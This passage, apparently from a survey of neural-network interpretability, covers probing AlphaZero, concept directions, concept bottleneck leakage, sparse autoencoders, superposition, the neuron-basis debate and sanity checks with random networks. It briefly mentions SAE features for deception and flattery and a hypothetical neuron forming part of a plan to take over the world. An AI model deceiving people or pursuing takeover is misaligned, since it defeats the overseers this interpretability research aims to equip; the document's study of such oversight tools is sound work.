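Many concepts became readable during training, often from around step 32,000 of a million. From step 64,000, probes at the tenth block predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation with an r² above 0.75. Accuracy for "the opponent threatens checkmate" rose throughout the network, which suggests that the network itself looks at least one move ahead. For threats and piece imbalance, accuracy peaked in an early block and then fell sharply. Later blocks either discard this information or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

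For some concepts, many of them about pawns, the probes had low or near-zero accuracy everywhere. AlphaZero may not represent the pawn concepts, or the penalty may have lowered the probes' accuracy, because a board usually has many pawns and a probe limited to a few activations may not cover them all.

McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where a probe's prediction of Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 of these positions where the probe rated White higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such a capture because its search handles exchanges separately, but AlphaZero's network has more reason to take it into account. The researchers say this was the first concept and network block they tried.

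To relate the concepts to AlphaZero's decisions, the researchers predicted its estimate of the result from a weighted sum of concept values. Material, the value of the pieces on the board, began to matter at 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000. Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, studied games between versions of AlphaZero and described a similar order. He judged that the 16,000-step version had a crude understanding of material, and that the main advance between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety.

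A second training run gave similar concept scores, but similar concepts don't guarantee similar play. Four runs with different seeds differed on Black's best reply to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two gave a knight move probabilities of 93% and 89%, while the other two favoured a pawn move and gave the knight move less than 8%. The two moves are about equally good according to chess theory.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show only correlations. A probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept, and no value of r² proves that a concept is present. Human concepts also don't cover everything AlphaZero has learned. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports teaching some of AlphaZero's own concepts to four grandmasters.

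### How labels limit the search

A search that uses labelled examples can only find concepts that have labels. Bau and colleagues point out that a unit may match something people would recognise and still score badly because Broden has no label for it. In the results, such a unit looks the same as one with no clear meaning.

Longer lists help, but good labels are scarce. In *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) made their own examples by cutting legs, heads and torsos out of photographs and pasting them onto random noise. They compared three object detectors using concept directions derived from these images, and report that similar concepts appeared at similar relative depths. However, body parts on noise are unlike anything the detectors saw in training, so the directions may not be quite the ones that matter in ordinary photographs.

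The choice of examples also affects what a direction represents. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the example CEOs wore suits. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) calls a direction entangled if it represents another concept besides the one in its label.

Entanglement can reverse a TCAV result. In the zebra example, suppose unit 1 responds to stripes, unit 2 responds to grass, and the striped photographs were taken outdoors. The direction (0.8, 0.6) mixes stripes with grass. If the zebra score subtracted 3a₂ instead of a₂, S would be −0.2 for four photographs and −1.8 for the fifth. The TCAV score would be 0, as if stripes counted against "zebra". Along the pure stripe direction, (1, 0), S is 2 for the first four photographs and 0 for the fifth, so the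 score is still 0.8. The significance test wouldn't detect this, because the direction is stable as long as the striped examples stay the same.

Kim and colleagues suggest training related concepts against each other instead of against random pictures, for example stripes against dots and meshes. This removes whatever the related examples have in common, but not a background that appears only with the stripes. Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the directions of related concepts to check for unexpected overlap. In a model that classifies skin lesions, they found that entanglement made some TCAV results impossible to interpret, and that the choice of negative examples could substantially change what a direction meant.

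Some concepts can't be separated even with perfect examples. McGrath and colleagues mention a queen that is pinned to its king. Moving it out of danger would expose the king to check, so the rules of chess prevent one property from changing without the other.

Results from one layer may not hold in another. Nicolson and colleagues call concept directions in two layers consistent if, for every input, adding one to the earlier layer has the same effect as adding the other to the later layer. A single ReLU can make this impossible. Adding 1 to an input of 2 raises the unit's output by 1, but adding 1 to an input of −3 leaves the output at 0, so no fixed change in the later layer matches both cases. They recommend testing several layers. They also show that a direction can depend on where a concept appears in the image, such as whether stripes are on the left, and suggest plotting this dependence.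 Researchers can also use it to check whether a classifier treats the same object differently in different places.

None of these remedies shows what else a layer represents. In the chess study, r² is the share of a concept's variation that the layer can predict, not the share of the layer's activity that the concept explains. If one of a block's 16,384 activations tracked king safety exactly and the rest were unrelated to it, r² would still be 1.

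### Building the concepts in

Engineers can also train a network that has to use chosen concepts, rather than search for concepts in a finished one. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues split the network into two parts. The first predicts concept values from the input, ĉ = g(x), and the second predicts the answer from those values alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). One of their models grades arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs. If a flaw in the image leads the model to predict a bone spur that isn't there, a radiologist who notices the error can correct that value, which changes the grade.

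On X-rays, the best bottleneck models had an average error of 0.42 on the grading scale, slightly better than a standard network's 0.44. When identifying 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model was wrong 20% of the time and the standard network 17.5%. Koh and colleagues also trained linear probes to find the bird attributes in the standard network. The probes were wrong 9.3% of the time, about three times as often as the bottleneck models. Looking for these concepts in a standard network was therefore less accurate than using a bottleneck model, but a bottleneck model is a new network and doesn't explain the standard one.

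There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the second part learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, it learns from the predictions of the first part, which has already finished training. In joint training, both parts learn together, and the loss is the task error plus λ times the concept error. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) exposed a weakness in joint training by giving X-ray models a single concept. The table shows the error in the predicted grade for models given the first concept on the paper's list, the last concept, or all ten.

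| What predicts the grade | Concept 1 alone | Concept 10 alone | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| True concept values | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent model | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential model | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Joint model | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

With concept 10 alone, the joint model did far better than the true value of that concept allows, and almost as well as with all ten. Its single concept unit must therefore have carried a lot of other information about the grade, which is called leakage. With all ten concepts, joint training had almost no advantage, so leakage seems to help most when the list of concepts is incomplete.

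Leakage is possible because a concept value is usually a decimal number. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies, with tumour grade as a concept. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. The model might output 0.90 for a high-grade tumour that hasn't spread and 0.99 for one that has. Both round to "high grade", so the concept accuracy is perfect, but the second part of the model can use the difference. A clinician who corrected the value to 1 would also unknowingly signal that the cancer had spread.

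Parisini and colleagues distinguish leakage about the task from leakage about other concepts. The first occurs when

I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and c is the true concept value. The second has the same form, with another concept in place of the answer y. Their scores for the two kinds predicted how well models respond to corrections. Such scores are estimates, and Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found for a related measure that its stability depends on the classifier used to calculate it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a simpler check: predict the answer from the concepts least correlated with it, once with their true values and once with the model's. If the model's values do better, they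 contain something extra.

The surest remedy for leakage is a hard bottleneck, in which the two parts train independently and only a 0 or 1 passes between them for each concept. Concept embedding models instead give each concept a whole vector, which raises accuracy but leaves much more room for leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that these embedding models may be less interpretable than the original design. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which used one seed per model, task leakage was 0.098 for an embedding model and 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model. It was 0.002 for an energy-based model, but only because that model predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

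Preventing leakage by restricting a model to its bottleneck can make it substantially worse at the task (*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, 2026). In the cancer example, a model with a hard bottleneck would recommend the same treatment whether or not the tumour had spread. A leaky model could recommend the right treatment, but the clinician would see only "high grade" as the reason.

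## Finding concepts without labels: neurons and sparse autoencoders

Researchers can find concepts without labels by dividing a layer's activity into parts and then working out what each part responds to. Single neurons are the obvious parts to start with because the network already has them. Researchers run thousands of inputs through the network, collect the ones that activate a neuron most strongly, and look for what these inputs have in common.

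### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

One neuron in InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which made this approach look doubtful. According to AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, cats and cars share no known underlying feature, and the neuron came to respond to both by chance.

The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If that is true, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against treating the two terms as synonyms. For example, a layer of two neurons could store two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons would respond to both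 features, but the directions are at right angles, so they don't overlap.

A layer with two units can store three features if it uses three directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer stores a vector x, the sum of the directions of the features that are present. A later unit reads feature i by computing relu(d_i · x), where d_i is that feature's direction.

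| Features present | Stored vector | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone gives a perfect reading, because its overlap with the other two directions is negative and the ReLU removes it. Errors appear only when features coincide. If each feature occurs independently in 5% of inputs, two or more coincide in just 0.7% of them, and the average squared error is 0.004. A layer that stored two features perfectly and dropped the third would have an error of 0.05. Superposition has the lower error only when features are rare. If each feature occurred in half of all inputs, the error would be 0.56 with superposition and 0.50 for the layer that drops a feature.

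Packing more features into the same neurons makes confusion more likely. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives the example of a network that represents five concepts with two neurons and might mistake "dog" and "heart" together for "apple".

### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer does store features this way, researchers have to recover the overlapping directions without knowing in advance what they stand for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to do this. Its encoder converts the layer's activation vector x into a list of feature activations f, and its decoder rebuilds x from that list:

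f = relu(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and the columns form the dictionary, which usually has many times more features than the layer has units. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total activation so that most features are zero on any given input. λ sets the balance between the two. The columns must have a fixed length, such as 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate. Training the autoencoder doesn't change the network under study.

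Suppose the dictionary consists of the three directions above, the encoder reads along the same directions, and all the constants are zero. For x = (2, 0), the encoder outputs 2, 0 and 0, and the reconstruction is exact. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.2. Lowering the first output to 1.95 would reduce the loss to 0.1975, so the penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate active features. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations, setting the others to zero.

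For x = (0.5, 0.87), where features 1 and 2 both have strength 1, the encoder outputs 0.5 for each, so the reconstruction is half as long as x. Different encoder weights could correct the outputs for this pair, but no choice of weights and constants gives the correct outputs for all three pairs and for each feature alone. Even a dictionary with exactly the right directions can therefore give the wrong activations.

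### How a language model writes and scores the labels

Training produces a long list of directions without names. Nobody can label millions of them by hand, so researchers have a language model do it:

1. They collect passages in which the feature is strongly active and record its activation on each token.
2. A language model reads these and writes a short description.
3. A language model receives only the description and some new passages, and predicts the feature's activation on each token.
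4. The score is the match between the predicted and real activations, often measured as a correlation.

Suppose the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the predictions are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, even though the description misses one of the two tokens where the feature is active. Such scores depend mostly on the strongest activations.

Some labels are also too vague to test. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists a feature from layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B with the machine-written label "clean and prepared processing". A reader would struggle to guess from this label which texts would activate the feature.

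OpenAI applied the same procedure to the neurons of GPT-2 XL in 2023, with GPT-4 writing the descriptions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that the descriptions captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

SAEs at first seemed to do far better. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained one on a one-layer transformer with 512 feed-forward neurons. They rated neurons and features by hand for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature scored 12.

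In 2024 Anthropic scaled this up to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its main commercial models. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features for the residual stream at the middle of the network. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in photographs, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. Others responded to errors in code, flattery or deception. The researchers cautioned that a feature for lying doesn't show that a model lies, since any model that can represent the concept of lying might have one.

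SAEs have since become a commercial tool. Goodfire, which sells interpretability products, trained one on Llama-3-8B. Its paper *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* reports that chat data gave the most useful features for chat applications. In October 2025 Goodfire announced that the Japanese internet company Rakuten was using probes built on SAE features to detect personal information.

Confidence in the method still fell. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives several reasons. Different teams got different dictionaries from the same model, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text unrelated to religion. For practical jobs such as lie detection, SAEs generally did no better than simpler methods. Dictionaries of trained networks also often score about the same on common measures as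 dictionaries of networks with random weights. Researchers still disagree about steering, or changing a model's output by turning features up or down. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) mentions one paper whose title says that simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering, and a reply whose title says the opposite.

### The case for going back to neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued that researchers had never needed SAEs to untangle networks. He helped discover the curve detectors and popularise superposition, and now works at Goodfire, which was valued at $1.25 billion in February, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Goodfire has an obvious interest in the idea that people can understand networks, but the essay also casts doubt on the kind of dictionary that the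 company built.

Cammarata's first argument is about the cat-and-car neuron, which he now describes as a detector of V shapes. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Anyone can think up a common property for cats and cars after seeing them, so a description is more convincing if it also predicts which other images will and won't activate the neuron.

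His second argument is about InceptionV1 as a whole. When he first studied it, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements but the same size and data, and found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had one for each kind, but these neurons didn't mix unrelated things. This is the strongest part of his case against superposition, which predicts more mixing when there are fewer units to store features.

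He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires related uses during training, each developing from an earlier one. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Another appeared to respond to "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes him as finding that the decoded addresses contained "pr" words.

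The figure that attracted most attention comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights. In Qwen and many other recent models, a neuron's activation is a product of two readings of the residual stream x:

a = silu(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g and u are learned weights, and silu is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole" of the neuron. In the original version of the essay, before he revised it on 30 October, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

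These percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The percentages also depend on whether researchers count a unit's positive and negative poles separately. In the example with three features, the second unit is positive for feature 2 and negative for feature 3, so it would count as two poles with one job each, even though the layer is in superposition.

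The 1.7% and 90% figures are also not directly comparable, as thezvi points out. They come from different models, and the 1.7% counted only neurons whose activations a short description could predict reasonably well, which is a much stricter standard. Cammarata has also examined GPT-2 XL, the model from 2023, and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. That figure comes from the same model as the 1.7%, but the standards still differ.

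### Objections and first tests

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he finds the definition of a single meaning too loose, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. The "do it yourself" neuron illustrates his objection, since "iy" and "do it yourself" share neither a sequence of letters nor a meaning, and are linked only because training connected both to "diy". If such a link is enough to give a neuron a single meaning, few neurons will count as polysemantic.

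Nanda's other objection would hold even if every neuron had a clear meaning. He told Hindustan Times that researchers might understand some of what a neuron does but would find it hard to guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks. Other researchers were harsher. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals (both reported in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026)).

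The technical companion paper followed on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Cammarata is one of the authors. They report three results:

- **Few neurons matter at a time.** Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.
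- **Most neurons have one main role.** The researchers traced which earlier neurons activate a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.
- **Descriptions predict activity.** With only a written description, a language model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also removed neurons and put in activations simulated from their descriptions. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

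The 95% comes from an easy test, since a passage about Colorado differs obviously from random text. Telling it from a passage about Utah would be harder. The repair experiment is better evidence because it checks a description against what the neuron does in the model, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues also concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Their sparsity result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) extended the test to 23 models with public weights. For each model, the study measured how many neurons had to stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number rose in all four families of dense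 models, by a factor of 1.4 to 20.5. So even if every neuron in the largest Gemma model had a clear label, a full account of a single token would have to include more than 250,000 neurons.

Tigges and colleagues also left out an expert that is active on every token. According to inneratom-ai, including it raises the share of active neurons their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%, or to 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens by type.

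Support for neurons has also come from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two seem unrelated, but the neuron adds the token "John" in both cases, because the program is called John the Ripper. The neuron's automatic description, based only on the inputs that activate it, doesn't mention John.

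Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They interpreted the neurons' outputs with the J-lens, which could miss a second contribution that has no single token of its own. They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact.

None of these tests settles whether networks use superposition, because even if most neurons each represent one feature, a layer can still store further features as patterns across several neurons. But some of the evidence for superposition has weakened. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, re-examined a toy model that seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. They found that the model mixes its inputs through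 a noisy residual stream, and concluded that it probably isn't computing in superposition.

The choice of texts also limits what these percentages mean. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that researchers took up this work partly to explain and anticipate unexpected harmful behaviour. A neuron's description may be accurate on ordinary text but fail in the unusual situations where such behaviour appears.

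### Circular and curved features

Using neurons or SAE features to find concepts assumes that each concept is one direction and only its strength varies. Some concepts don't fit this assumption. The small network that adds numbers with remainders represents each number as an angle, and a network could represent the days of the week similarly, as seven points on a circle.

If the circle has a radius of 1 and Monday is at (1, 0), Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43). The midpoint of the straight line between them is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre and far from every day. The route from Monday to Thursday that passes through Tuesday and Wednesday follows the circle.

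Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes this problem in a model of the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car has to get out of a valley. The car's position is a single number, but the model doesn't store it along a straight line. When the researchers moved the activations in a straight line from one position to another, the output became garbled along the way. Some of these lines crossed the activations for a third position, and the car jumped there.

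A dictionary can still reconstruct a circle. If it has k evenly spaced directions and uses one at a time, the squared error is at most sin²(180°/k) of the total, which is 15% for eight directions and 1% for 32. But the researchers then have 32 features that look like separate concepts, when the network has only one quantity that varies. They can recover the circle by checking that all 32 directions lie in one plane, but only if they know which of the dictionary's millions of directions belong together, and the loss function doesn't group them.

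### Splitting and absorption

An ordinary concept can also split into several features, which is called feature splitting. The smallest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, one mainly for the letters, one for the digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text. All four descriptions are reasonable, so there is no single correct list of the model's concepts. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has 34 million features because researchers chose that size.

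Splitting can be useful, since researchers can pick the level of detail they need. Feature absorption is more misleading. Suppose a layer stores "starts with S" along a direction p and "snake" along q, with both directions of length 1 and at right angles. On the word "snake", the activation is p + q. There are two dictionaries that reconstruct this word and all other S words exactly:

- One has the directions p and q. On "snake" both features are active at 1, so the total activation is 2.
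- The other has p and the combined direction (p + q)/√2. On "snake" only the combined feature is active, at √2, or 1.41.

The second dictionary has the lower loss, so training favours it. Its first feature is active on "sand" and "stream" but not on "snake". Anyone who tested it on a few S words would label it "starts with S" and miss the exceptions. Keeping the k largest activations instead of using a sparsity penalty doesn't solve this, because the second dictionary also needs fewer active features.

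The Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, reduces the problem. During training, a small first part of the dictionary has to reconstruct the activations on its own, as does a larger part that includes it, and so on. A general feature such as "starts with S" has to be useful in a smaller part, where "snake" isn't available, so the specific feature is less likely to replace the general one.

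### What the dictionary leaves out

The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. The unexplained part may include noise, curved features that a few directions fit badly, and features that rarely appear in the dictionary's training data. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic as saying that a large fraction of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

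A small share of the variance can have a large effect on a model's behaviour, as the J-space had on what models reported. Researchers therefore can't judge from the size of the reconstruction error how much of the model's behaviour they are missing.

Neurons have an advantage over SAEs in that they leave no reconstruction error, because a feed-forward block's output is exactly the sum of what its neurons add. But researchers then ignore the weak activations, which also leaves part of the output unexplained. Neurons also cover only the feed-forward blocks, so attention heads need a separate explanation.

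## Tests where the right answer is known

Nobody has a correct list of the features in a real language model, so researchers can't check a dictionary of features against one. They can get closer to such a check with two kinds of artificial test. In the first, they apply a method to an untrained network or to meaningless labels, where a sound method should find nothing. In the second, they build or train a network around a known feature, circuit or goal and see whether the method recovers it.

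### Saliency maps of random networks

A saliency map that convincingly outlines the bird in a photograph may not reflect the classifier, since an edge detector can outline the bird without using the classifier at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a classifier has learned. They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random ones, block by block from the output back to the input. After each step they compared the new map with the original.

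When all the weights were random, maps of the plain gradient changed a lot, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant that sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, stayed almost the same. The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. On a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as important, although the shuffled labels were unrelated to its shape.

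In the integrated gradients maps, the outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks had random weights, but the signs of the attributions became scrambled, and their rank correlation with the original map dropped to about zero almost immediately. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same drop as soon as the last layer is random. The image also shapes the map, because with a black baseline every black pixel gets an attribution of zero. A white digit on a black background therefore keeps its shape in the map whatever the weights are, and someone who judges the map by eye may think it explains the network.

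Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that these failures may come from the test images. In a picture of a single digit, a trained network's map should highlight the digit, but the digit is also the only thing a random network can respond to, so similar maps from the two networks are not evidence against the method.

They therefore designed tasks for which they knew the correct map. For one task, they paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a classifier to name only the one from a fixed group of five classes. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this test.

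Guided backpropagation can thus give the same map for a trained and a random network, but it doesn't always. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful map must depend on the network, but they object that the test is too weak to rank the methods that pass it. A map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, applies it to the maps of a new image classifier and reports that they change substantially.

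### Probes and dead salmon

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang introduced a way to check whether a probe has learned the task by itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict these labels from a network's activations. The network can't have learned labels that the researchers invented after it was trained, so a probe that succeeds must have memorised which word has which label.

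A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose two probes both identify parts of speech with 97% accuracy, but one gets 90% of the control task's arbitrary labels right and the other only 70%. Their selectivities are 7 and 27 points, so the second probe is better evidence about the network. Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. In ELMo, an early language model, probes on the first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective.

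A control task tests only the probe, so to check whether training produced what the probe detects, researchers can run the same probe on a network with random weights, as Alain and Bengio did. Méloux and colleagues (2025) recommend doing this routinely in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They had deliberately not corrected for testing many places at once. Without that correction, a thousand tests on pure noise with a 5% threshold produce about 50 false findings.

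Méloux and colleagues got a similar result from BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights. Some patterns in its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive. A standard correction for the number of tests should remove those correlations. But a probe also predicted sentiment better than chance, and this success has a different cause, so they propose comparing the trained network's score with the scores of B random networks:

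p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p is 4/101, or 0.04. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 is the smallest number that can give a result below the usual threshold of 0.05.

They ran the test with 100 random versions of BERT. The sentiment probe did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained network, but it didn't do significantly better than on the random networks at any layer. The probe for parts of speech did so only at the middle layers. The sentiment probe probably works on random networks because even they turn "wonderful" and "terrible" into different vectors, and a probe can learn which of them goes with good reviews. BERT may still have learned a good deal about sentiment, but the probe's accuracy on these 1,000 sentences isn't clear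 evidence that it did.

The outcome also depends on which weights researchers randomise. In a third experiment, Méloux and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They kept the trained token vectors and randomised only the blocks after them. The token vectors alone gave an r² of about 0.45, and the random blocks lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained blocks did better than the random ones, and in the final layers the difference was far larger than the random variation. Much of the model's apparent map of the world was therefore in the token vectors before any layer had processed them. If the researchers had randomised those vectors too, they would have attributed the whole map to training without learning which part of the model held it.

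Some researchers expect better methods to make such tests unnecessary. Méloux and colleagues reply that many of the improvements so far, such as limits on a probe's capacity, are statistical remedies that the field has adopted one at a time. They don't require the tests for exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. Shuffling the captions to calibrate CKA follows the same logic as their proposal.

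### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of them with random weights. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then wrote descriptions for 100 features from each SAE. To score a description, they showed Llama passages with some tokens marked and asked it whether the marked tokens were the ones that activate the feature.

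In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A further control scored close to chance, so not everything passes the test. In that control, the researchers replaced each token's vector with new random numbers every time the token appeared, so the model had no consistent vector for "snake". In an ordinary random transformer, "snake" always enters as the same vector, and the random layers transform it fairly consistently. An SAE can find the resulting direction, and the description "the word snake" predicts its activity well. That description is correct, but it isn't evidence of anything the model learned.

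Most features of the random models seem to have been of this simple kind. Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each feature's activity over different tokens. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, while features in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens in every layer. The dictionaries therefore differed, but the average description score did not reflect the difference.

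Some evidence suggests that SAEs do learn something from trained models, and Heap and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Bricken and colleagues found that description scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and the gap between trained and random versions was also wider for the smaller Pythia models. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be a special case because most words are rare, so the input already contains rare and meaningful properties, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork needn't be rare.

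A high average description score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found features the model learned, at least in larger language models. This weakens one of the main arguments for SAEs from the previous section, though other evidence, such as a successful intervention, can still support an individual feature.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model alone and randomised parts of the SAE. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they trained SAEs with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. They compared these with three versions in which some directions started at random and could not learn freely:

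- In the frozen-decoder version, the direction that each feature writes never changes. The encoder still learns when the feature should be active.
- In the soft-frozen version, the writing direction can change, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point has to stay at 0.8 or above.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the direction that each feature reads never changes. Training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.

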